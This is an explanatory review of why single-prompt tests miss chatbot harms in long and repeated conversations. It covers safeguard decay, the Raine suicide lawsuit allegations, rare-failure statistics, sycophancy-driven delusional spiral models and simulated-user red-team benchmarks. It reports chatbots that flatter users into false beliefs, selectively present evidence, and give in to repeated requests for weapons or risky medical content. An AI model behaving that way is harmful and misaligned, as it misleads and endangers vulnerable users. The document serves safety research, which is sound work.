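# Gaps in AI chatbot safety research and the difficulty of testing long and repeated conversations

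## How chatbots carry a conversation, and which safety questions are open

AI chatbots are programs that answer people's messages in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learned to continue a text piece by piece by training on enormous amounts of text. People use them for homework and code, and for advice on illness, marriage or despair. ChatGPT alone had more than one billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

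Developers test a model before release to see whether it produces harmful replies, such as instructions for self-harm. For years, most of these tests consisted of one prompt and one reply. Many of the harms that users and families have since reported took hundreds of messages or months of daily use to develop. To catch such harms, a test has to run for a long time and include either a person or something that behaves like one. Some tests need a real person, but researchers cannot ethically lead a vulnerable person towards harm.

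### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model stores nothing between one reply and the next. Each time the user sends a message, the chatbot's software sends the model a single text containing the company's instructions, the earlier messages from both sides, and the new message at the end. Researchers call this text the context. The model writes a reply, and the software adds it to the context and sends everything again with the user's next message.

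A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot. Some researchers count a message and its reply together as one turn, so a "20-turn" test may contain 20 messages or 40. A session is one conversation thread, from its first message until the user opens a new thread.

OpenAI has published the exact format for two models whose weights anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes special markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. When instructions conflict, the models are trained to give priority to the system message, then the developer's message, then the user's, and last the model's own earlier replies and the output of tools such as web search.

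These models also reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI tells developers to delete that reasoning from past turns. If a model reasons at turn 4 that the user may be in danger and then writes a mild, friendly reply, only the reply is left at turn 60.

The context for these two models can hold at most 131,072 tokens (short pieces of text), or very roughly 100,000 English words. When a conversation outgrows that limit, the software has to drop or condense part of the context, which may include a warning sign from the first evening. Well before then, the company's instructions become a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. Instructions of 1,000 words make up half the context when the conversation is 1,000 words long, and about 1% when it reaches 100,000.

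Many products have memory features that carry information about a user from one session into later ones. Often the software stores short notes, such as "the user is 16" or "the user prefers blunt answers", and inserts them into the context of a new session. The new session then starts with a partial picture of the user, based on whatever the software happened to save.

### Where the safeguards sit

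Much of a chatbot's caution comes from safety training. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on how to respond to risky requests. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer in supportive language. The models are also meant to refer suicidal users in the United States to the 988 crisis line. This training gives a model a tendency rather than a fixed rule triggered by certain words. Because the model reads the entire context as it writes, 300 earlier messages can make a cautious reply more or less likely.

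Other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks ChatGPT's replies and blocks those that break the safety rules. Protections are stricter for minors and people who have not logged in. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking had sometimes failed, usually because the classifier rated the content as less severe than it was. ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions, and a small team reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else.

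Outside researchers often test a model through its API, the interface that lets software query it, and the responses can differ from what a person sees in the app. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes some of the differences as they stood that August. Developers using the API attach their own message to every prompt and call a particular model. In ChatGPT, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, and smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached the usage limit. A long ChatGPT conversation could therefore begin with one model and end with another, and an API test of either model alone would not reproduce it. A week after its August statement, the company announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, a step that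 an API test may also lack.

API tests can make a chatbot look less safe or safer than the consumer product. The product may have a filter that would have stopped a bad reply, or it may have stored notes about the user that make a bad reply more likely.

### Four kinds of failure

Chatbots can go wrong in long conversations in several ways, though people talk about these as a single problem. A test built for one can miss the others. The examples here are invented.

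Safeguards can weaken within a session. For example, a woman recovering from an eating disorder might ask for an extreme diet plan, and the chatbot declines and suggests a dietitian. After two hundred more messages about recipes, her sister's wedding and a dress, she asks again, and the chatbot provides the plan. A test of only her first request would have recorded a success. This is a long-horizon failure, meaning unsafe behaviour that appears or worsens as an interaction lengthens and that a short test would miss.

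Warning signs can also be spread across sessions that each look harmless. For example, a man asks on Monday how to get over a breakup. On Thursday, in a new session, he asks how to find out which gym someone uses, and on Sunday he asks what time it gets dark in a certain town. These questions would worry anyone who read all three together. This is a multi-session failure, meaning one that can be seen only by considering several sessions with the same user together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same pattern and introduces short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations as a remedy.

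A user and a chatbot can increasingly reinforce each other's false beliefs, which researchers call a delusional spiral and have found in real transcripts. For example, a retired engineer might mention that the licence plates near his house seem to repeat. The chatbot calls this intriguing and asks what the pattern might mean. He comes back with forty plates and a theory, the chatbot helps him refine it, and by the weekend he is sure that someone is sending him messages. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, contributes to such exchanges. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might strengthen this belief by exploring it with curiosity. Delusional spirals are hard to test for because they depend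 on how the user and chatbot influence each other, and a simulated user with a fixed script can't become more convinced in response to the chatbot.

The last kind is slow change in the person. Suppose a student asks for help wording a message to her flatmate and gets good advice. Four months later she consults the chatbot before every difficult conversation, has stopped ringing her brother, and gets anxious when the app is down. A reviewer could read every reply she received and find nothing to object to, so detecting this kind of dependence requires measuring how the student changes over time.

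### How the problem became public

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August (*Raine v. OpenAI*, 2025). Their claims are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that it is responsible.

According to the parents, their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, and they eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The memory feature was on by default and he left it on. The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. Nothing stopped the conversations. If those figures are right, the software flagged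 many individual messages, but the system lacked a step that triggered action when the count rose.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The parents' account is partly consistent with the claim about referrals, because they also describe replies that mentioned crisis resources but continued with the dangerous subject. A test that checks only whether a hotline number appears would pass those replies.

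In its August statement, published on the day of the filing, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a user who correctly gets a hotline when first mentioning suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period gets an answer that goes against the safeguards. The company added that it was researching how to keep ChatGPT's behaviour sound when someone expresses intent in one chat and later starts another. OpenAI thus confirmed that short tests could make its own product look safer than it is, but it did not estimate how often the safeguards weakened or how many messages it took.

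More lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. Private plaintiffs filed four more in San Francisco the same day, and many of the earlier California cases are now part of one coordinated proceeding. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, so the quality of the company's testing is now at issue in court.

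### The habit of testing one prompt at a time

To test GPT-4, OpenAI gave the model prompts meant to elicit hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice, then used classifiers and human readers to check whether its responses contained any. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI used these tests because they ran automatically and made it easy to compare successive versions of a model during training. OpenAI used them alongside other work, including adversarial testing by people.

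Two reviews, Weidinger and colleagues' *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which covered the field, and Röttger and colleagues' *SafetyPrompts*, which covered open datasets, found that most evaluations scored individual replies to prompts that researchers had written. When testers used several turns, they often played an attacker who was trying to break the model. Developers can learn little from such tests about someone in distress who talks to a chatbot every evening and isn't trying to break it.

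By August 2025 the older tests were no longer informative. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 card that recent models scored close to perfectly on the standard set, and it introduced a second set of multi-turn conversations modelled on real use. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, avoided unsafe output about self-harm instructions in 100% of cases on the standard set and 73.5% on the new one. His parents cite these figures in *Raine v. OpenAI* as evidence that single-prompt tests had concealed the danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss card gives the same figures.

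OpenAI deliberately made the new set more difficult and expected lower scores for that reason, so the gap of 26.5 percentage points can't be attributed to conversation length alone. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to give the same model the same request at turn 1 and again at, say, turn 200.

OpenAI's earlier multi-turn tests were static. The model received a finished dialogue, and testers scored its final reply. In the newer tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person, talks with the chatbot. The conversation depends on the chatbot's answers, and every reply gets a score. OpenAI still listed tests of this type in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that October.

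OpenAI reported that roughly 99% of its newer models' replies complied with its policies in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These percentages measure individual replies. For a person who sends hundreds of messages, the share of conversations without any bad reply is probably a more useful measure.

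### Five open questions

Most disagreements about chatbot safety in long use come back to one of these.

1. **Do safeguards hold as a conversation gets longer?** OpenAI's statement establishes that they sometimes did not. How quickly they weaken, and in which models, is unsettled. So is the cause: length itself may be to blame, or long conversations may simply reach darker subjects.

2. **Does anyone notice risk that is spread over separate conversations?** A model can react only to what is in its context. The answer therefore depends on memory and on whatever monitoring the company runs in the background, and both differ from product to product.

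3. **What do months of use do to people?** In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI called emotional dependency particularly challenging to measure. Transcripts alone will not settle it, since a person may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely, or become lonelier because they talk to it. OpenAI also conceded in September 2026 that most evaluations of AI in mental health had concentrated on emergencies, which leaves out most of what happens in an ordinary month.

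4. **How common are serious failures?** The technical term is the base rate: how often something occurs among all users or all conversations. Lawsuits cannot supply it, because they count only the people who sued. Developers' tests cannot either, when they consist of hard cases picked for being hard. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI measured worse self-harm scores than for the previous model, saw no increase in undesirable replies during live trials, and said it would investigate the disparity. The stakes are large even if the rate is tiny. One serious failure a week per 100,000 users would mean 10,000 a week among a billion.

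5. **Which protections work?** Companies have added hotline referrals, break reminders, parental controls and routing to other models, often around the time that they changed the model underneath. When outcomes improve, it is hard to tell which change deserves the credit. Some protections may also do harm, for instance a flat refusal that ends the conversation for someone who has nobody else to talk to that night.

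## What theory and arithmetic say about testing long conversations

Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A tester who reads 100 replies will probably find no harmful ones. A person who receives 350 replies has about a 30% chance of getting at least one, and heavy users receive that many quickly. The 650 messages a day that Adam Raine's parents describe would include about 325 replies from ChatGPT.

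If each reply in a conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n replies are fine with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 350, that is 29.5%. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p times n, so making a conversation ten times longer raises the risk about as much as making each reply ten times more likely to fail.

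OpenAI reports that roughly 99% of replies were compliant in simulated conversations about self-harm. By the same formula, if the other 1% fell at random, 63% of conversations with 100 replies would contain at least one violation. The real share could be much lower, because violations may cluster in a few conversations, but a percentage of replies can't show whether they do.

Even a model that refuses in every test may have a p above zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training. When the models always picked the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the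 five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

### When failures are not independent

Assuming that replies are independent is convenient but probably wrong, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so one concession can make another more likely. Risk also varies within a conversation. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object to a similar calculation about single tokens, in which a model with a 1% error rate per token gets a 100-token text entirely right only 37% of the time. They argue that errors cluster at a few decision points, whose number may grow much more slowly than the text. Their paper synthesizes other people's results and isn't about safety, but the point also applies to harm in conversations. Most of what people write to a chatbot gives it little opportunity to do harm, so doubling the length of a conversation need not double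 the risk if the second half is about a harmless topic such as recipes.

Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live after treatment, can describe risk without assuming independence. The hazard at reply t, written h(t), is the chance that the first failure comes at reply t, given that none came before. The survival curve S(t) is the share of conversations still free of failure after t replies:

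S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The earlier formula applies when the hazard is constant. Other hazards give very different results, as these three invented chatbots show. Each fails on 0.1% of first replies.

| Hazard per reply | At least one failure in 20 replies | At least one failure in 350 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 2.0% | 30% |
| 0.1% for the first 100 replies, then 1% | 2.0% | 93% |
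| 5% in one conversation out of 50, zero in the rest | 1.3% | 2% |

A test of first replies would give all three chatbots the same rating. A test of 20-reply conversations would also give the first two the same rating, no matter how many conversations it included. Distinguishing the third from the first two at that length would take several thousand conversations with each chatbot.

A tester can't work out the hazard or the survival curve from an average score per reply. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations of 100 replies each and finds ten bad replies. The score is 99.9% whether all ten occurred in one conversation, leaving 99 people with a clean conversation, or in ten different ones, leaving only 90. The score is also the same whether the failures came at reply 3 or reply 90.

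Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to nine models in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, pushed back up to eight times with misleading hints, emotional appeals or claims of expertise, and recorded the round in which it first gave a wrong answer. (A round is one prompt and one reply.) Over 36,951 turns, an abrupt change of meaning from one prompt to the next sharply raised the hazard. A large cumulative change in meaning since the start went with a lower hazard, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that models adapt. But conversations that had already survived several shifts may have been less prone to failure from the start. In the last row of the table, the average hazard among surviving conversations falls over time although the chatbot never changes, because the fragile conversations fail early and drop out.

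Most such studies are also short. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) plots survival until the first unsafe turn, but its conversations stop at turn 10. Statisticians call a conversation censored if it has had no unsafe turn when observation ends, and count it as safe up to that point. This is fair, but it gives them no information about turn 200. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested instruction following for up to 50 turns. Performance fell most steeply at turns 4–5 and again at turns 11–12, and nobody could have predicted the second drop from the first three turns.

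Real chat logs can also violate the assumption, usual in survival methods, that conversations end for reasons unrelated to their risk. A person may close the app because the chatbot has started to disturb them, or stay up all night because it keeps agreeing with them.

### How many conversations a test needs

A tester may want to show that serious failures are rare. If the true failure rate is q per conversation, the probability that N independent conversations all have no serious failure is (1 − q)^N. When a test finds no failures, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any q that makes this probability smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − q)^N = 0.05 gives an upper limit on q of about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

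Three hundred conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If one conversation fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, where N is the number of conversations, and the tester needs about 47,000 in total to reach the same bound.

The bound also assumes that the conversations are sampled independently from the kind of use the tester cares about. Thirty thousand runs of the same 20 scripts mostly show how the model behaves on those 20 scripts. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewrites of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

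Some methods need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a set of 1,000 to the riskiest in a deployment of 100,000. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, so such methods matter most in that range.

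Angell and colleagues tested the reweighting trick on single queries, and it may not work for long conversations. Each conversation's weight is a ratio of two probabilities for the whole text, which is the product of the ratios for each token. Over 200 replies, a handful of conversations could end up with nearly all the weight. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for ChatGPT or Claude.

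A better shortcut may be to concentrate on the people at risk. Suppose serious failures happen only to users in a manic episode, who account for 1 in 1,000 conversations. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester has to show only that fewer than 1 in 10 of these users' conversations fail, and 30 conversations without a failure would be enough. But the tester has to be able to imitate these users realistically and be right that everyone else is safe. The difficulty also shifts from running enough tests to estimating how common these users are, on which there is much less evidence.

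### What length costs

Long conversations take a lot of computation to run because the software resends the whole context with every message. Suppose that one exchange, a user's message and the reply to it, takes 300 tokens. The model processes 300 tokens at the first exchange, 600 at the second and 60,000 at the two-hundredth. The total is 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 6 million input tokens, for a conversation 60,000 tokens long. The total grows with the square of the length, so 400 exchanges take about 24 million. In the 200-exchange example, a simulated user that rereads the conversation before each message adds about 6 million tokens, and a judge model that rereads it to score each reply adds about another 6 million.

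At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, the chatbot's part in 30,000 such conversations would cost about $180,000. Caching lowers this cost because the provider stores the results of processing the unchanged part of the context and reuses them, so only the newest 300 tokens or so need full processing. If stored text cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill would fall to about $20,000, though it would still grow with the square of the conversation's length. Caching saves less when something near the start of the context changes, for instance when the software condenses old messages or inserts a new memory note.

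Many university groups can't afford these sums, though a large developer can. For tests with people, time is a bigger problem than money. At a minute per exchange, one 200-exchange conversation takes over three hours, and 30,000 of them take 100,000 hours. Nothing like caching can reduce that time for human participants. A study of six months' use also takes six months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

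Conversations also branch. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tried to cover every path within a small tree. A second copy of the model under test played a user who kept pressing for harmful material, and the researchers allowed two alternatives for every message on either side. The number of paths therefore doubled at each step, reaching 2,048 after 11 steps, which included only six replies from the chatbot. The researchers found this to be the practical limit. For a 101-step experiment, they sampled paths instead, because the full tree would have had about 2.5 × 10^30 paths.

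The size of the tree is less of an obstacle if the aim is to estimate an average, because a thousand paths chosen at random give much the same precision whether the tree has 2,048 branches or 10^30. But the tester can't claim to have checked everything. A sample can easily miss a rare, disastrous branch, and the 3/N bound still applies to it. The sample also reflects the habits of whoever plays the user. If the simulated user never goes quiet for a day and comes back angrier, none of the sampled paths will include that.

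### Models in which user and chatbot reinforce each other

So far, a failure has meant a bad reply that a tester could in principle identify. But a delusional spiral may develop without one, and several researchers have built mathematical models of how this could happen.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, imagine a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

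1. The user states an opinion. The more confident she is in an answer, the likelier she is to state it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
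4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

She calculates correctly but assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. One validating reply raises her confidence from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to state the same opinion again, and another validating reply raises her confidence to 69%. Once the replies in one direction outnumber those in the other by twelve, she is more than 99% sure.

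The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened half the time with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round, because the user was as likely to start leaning toward the false answer as toward the true one. Even sycophancy in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer.

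Two obvious remedies helped but did not solve the problem. The first limited the chatbot to true evidence, but it could still choose which truths to mention, and the spiral rate still rose with sycophancy. The second warned the user, so that she knew how a sycophantic chatbot works and estimated during the conversation how sycophantic hers was. She did worst against moderate sycophancy, because she soon recognized a chatbot that flattered her constantly. With both remedies in place, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true evidence misled her more often than one that could lie, perhaps because selective truth is harder to detect.

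The users are "ideal" only in how they reason. The unwarned user starts from a false premise about her source, and most of the spiral comes from that premise. The result for the warned user is more surprising, though the rates are much lower. In both versions the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence, so nobody else tells her that she sounds strange, and she never loses interest. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of sycophancy between 50% and 70% in leading models as a rough guide to realistic values, but those come from tests of whether a model gives in when a user disagrees, which is a different task from choosing evidence over 100 rounds.

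In this model, the chatbot follows the same rule in round 100 as in round 1, and only the user changes. A tester looking for safeguards that weaken with length would therefore find none. If the chatbot reports only true evidence, a tester who checked each reply for accuracy would also find nothing wrong.

The model describes real users only if a chatbot selects evidence that matches the opinion a user has just expressed, and users become more confident after each validating reply without discounting for flattery. It also predicts that people who start out equally unsure will develop different opinions, and that fewer people will end up certain of something false if they are randomly assigned to a less sycophantic version. Evidence that users return to their earlier level of doubt overnight, or after talking to a friend, would count against the model.

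Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way and test part of it. In their model, the chatbot produces examples that fit the user's current hypothesis. The average belief across many users doesn't change, but individual users become increasingly certain of whatever they guessed first. A study that measured only participants' average belief could therefore miss the effect.

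They then asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 over three rounds with a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on which examples to give. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because 8.4% of people found the rule with the confirming chatbot and 14.1% did with one told to contradict them, a difference that could be due to chance. The typical participant spent about five minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake.

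*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a later model in which the outcome depends on the chatbot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. If that product is below a critical value, a user with no initial leaning settles back into doubt. Above it, doubt becomes unstable and the user ends up in one of two firm beliefs. The paper contains no human data, but if its model is right, a chatbot could pass every test at a mild level of sycophancy and then cause spirals after a small change to its training. In Chandra and colleagues' basic model, by contrast, the risk starts to rise as soon as sycophancy does.

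Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, looked for mutual reinforcement in generated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user who worries that colleagues deliberately left them out of lunch, and another played the chatbot. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

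Across 300 ten-turn conversations, the chatbot's paranoia in one message predicted the user's paranoia in the next (coefficient 0.374), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.450). Both estimates control for the pairing of user and persona, the position in the conversation, and each side's own previous level of paranoia.

That is evidence of a loop between two language models. The same model wrote both sides and graded them, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage the paranoia. A language model playing a worried user tends to continue in the tone of the earlier text, whereas a real person might be reassured or lose interest. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated users limits what the study can show about human thinking.

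Their account holds only if both effects appear in conversations with real people. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a related model to real chat logs, but a topic that grows darker for some outside reason could still make both sides' messages less calm. A more convincing test would randomly replace some of a chatbot's replies with calmer ones and check whether the person's next message is calmer too. That might be acceptable with mildly worried volunteers, but not with people close to psychosis.

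*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticizes the paper's title. In psychiatry, a *folie à deux* begins with a psychotic person who passes a delusion to someone close to them. A chatbot isn't psychotic, so *Rethinking AI Psychosis* considers the comparison more figurative than accurate. This is a fair objection to the name, but the feedback loop requires only that the chatbot's text becomes more paranoid and that the user responds to it. Dohnány and colleagues make no strong claim that chatbots hold beliefs.

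### Does the chatbot change too?

Chandra and colleagues keep the chatbot's behaviour fixed, which may be too generous. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and asked the question again. They define a model's stated belief as the answer it gives, whatever is going on inside it. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5's answers had shifted on 54.7% of questions about moral dilemmas and safety requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet's on 24.9%. Reading alone had smaller effects. Grok 4's answers shifted on 27.2% of political questions after it read long political texts, and GPT-5's on 13.5%.

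The effect of length depended on what the researchers measured. Under persuasion, the models' stated answers shifted within the first few rounds and then levelled off, but their choices of action kept changing throughout the conversation. A tester who only asked a model for its opinion would have concluded too early that it had stopped changing. In the reading task, blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the shift. The general slant of a text seems to matter as well as its arguments, so a test that looks only for dangerous messages in the context may miss part of what causes the shift.

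These percentages aren't rates for ordinary chats. In the debates, the other side was trying to change the model's answer, and the researchers had chosen safety requests that different models already answered differently. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so some models would have changed their answers on a finely balanced question even without a debate. Geng and colleagues measured the shift immediately after the debate, so they don't know how long it lasts.

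In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that models drift further and further as a conversation grows. They compared the word probabilities of three smaller models with those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on task, during rewriting exercises and simulated customer-service conversations. The gap fluctuated around a stable level. In their mathematical model, each turn adds some random drift, and a restoring force pulls the system back more strongly the further it has strayed. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the stable level. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 on the study's scale.

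These conversations lasted about ten turns and were not about safety. But suppose the finding holds over hundreds of turns, and a chatbot's safeguards weaken a little and then stay at that level. Its hazard would level off too. The first row of the table shows the effect of a constant hazard. At 0.1% per reply, 30% of conversations have gone wrong by reply 350. Reminders that lower the hazard would slow the accumulation of failed conversations, but it would stop only if the hazard kept falling towards zero as the conversation went on.

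## Tests with simulated users

Testers need long conversations to find out whether a chatbot's safeguards keep weakening or level off, and in most tests a second language model plays the user. The tester writes a persona, such as a man of 34 who sleeps badly and thinks his neighbours are filming him, and a goal, such as getting the chatbot to agree with him. The second model receives the persona and goal as instructions and writes each message in response to the chatbot's last reply. The tester also sets a stopping rule, usually a maximum number of turns. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript against a list of criteria.

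Tests with simulated users harm nobody and are cheap. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of testing one chatbot on suicide risk at about $220. Simulated conversations are also harder to train for than fixed prompts, which lose their value once developers have trained on them, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out. The main weakness is that the simulated user may not behave like a person. If it doesn't, running more conversations only measures more precisely how the chatbot treats another language model.

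### Fifty-one replies under pressure

Salmani and Lewis ran much longer conversations than most, with up to 51 replies from the chatbot. They tested three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The simulated user kept pressing for either specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or dangerous information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

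Salmani and Lewis measure a conversation's length by its "depth", the number of messages from both speakers after the opening request. Depth 11 is the chatbot's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its fifty-first. They ran the full tree to depth 11 ten times and sampled 2,500 longer conversations per model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
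|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began around depth 3 or 4 and slowed later. The first column is less precise than it looks because it covers only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees. The 85% figure means 17 of those 20.

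These percentages include replies from conversations that had gone wrong long before. A model that turned unsafe at its third reply and stayed unsafe would add 48 more unsafe replies, all resulting from one failure. Suppose that a conversation never recovers once it has turned unsafe. Gemma's figures for the medical request would then mean that about 15% of the conversations that were still safe failed at each reply up to the sixth, and about 2% at each reply after that. Out of every 100 conversations, 85 would fail, and a test of six replies would catch 62 of those failures. Real conversations can recover, so the true figures may differ. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests measure the time to the first unsafe reply and how often a model recovers.

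The experiment also can't show that length caused the decline, because as the conversation grew, the user repeated the request and the model's partial concessions accumulated in the context. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this, and they checked one other explanation, that the user became more aggressive. The classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe over time, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. But a user who already has half an answer only needs to ask what comes next, which looks harmless out of context.

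Two other features of the design make the exact percentages uncertain. Each model played both the chatbot and the adversary, so a weak chatbot faced a weak adversary, and a difference between two models could come from either role. A single classifier also labelled everything, and it may have rated a vague reply more harshly because of the hostile messages before it.

Even so, the safe share fell by more than half in all six combinations, a drop that is probably too large for a biased classifier to explain. These three models often gave in to a user who kept asking. Security researchers have also shown that multi-turn attacks can extract material that a model at first refuses to give.

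### Simulating people in distress

Tests designed for mental health give the simulated user symptoms and a history instead of a single forbidden request.

The simplest of these tests uses a fixed script. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, for which a clinician wrote 16 scenarios. In each, the user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then to a plan to act on it. The user states the belief and the plan openly in half of the scenarios and hides them behind plausible requests in the rest. In Spiral-Bench, an open benchmark by the developer Sam Paech, the user can react to the chatbot's replies because a language model plays a suggestible person for 20 turns.

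*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, which combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission to do something risky. Its developers instructed the simulated user to stay in character while trying to provoke a failure. VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. Its 100 personas range from no risk to high risk, and some are reluctant to talk about it.

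The most aggressive of these tests is MHSafeEval, by Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026). The chatbot acts as a counsellor, and a simulated client tries to get it to behave harmfully. If the attempt fails, the software revises the client's approach using the judge model's feedback and tries again, up to five times.

| Test | Simulated users | Longest conversation | What is scored | A main result |
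|---|---|---|---|---|
| psychosis-bench | 16 scripts | 12 exchanges | Confirming delusions, enabling harm, suggesting outside help | No suggestion of help in 39.8% of conversations |
| SIM-VAIL | 30 profiles | 10 exchanges | 13 kinds of risk, each from 1 to 10 | Average concern of 1.02 for the best of nine chatbots and 3.02 for the second best |
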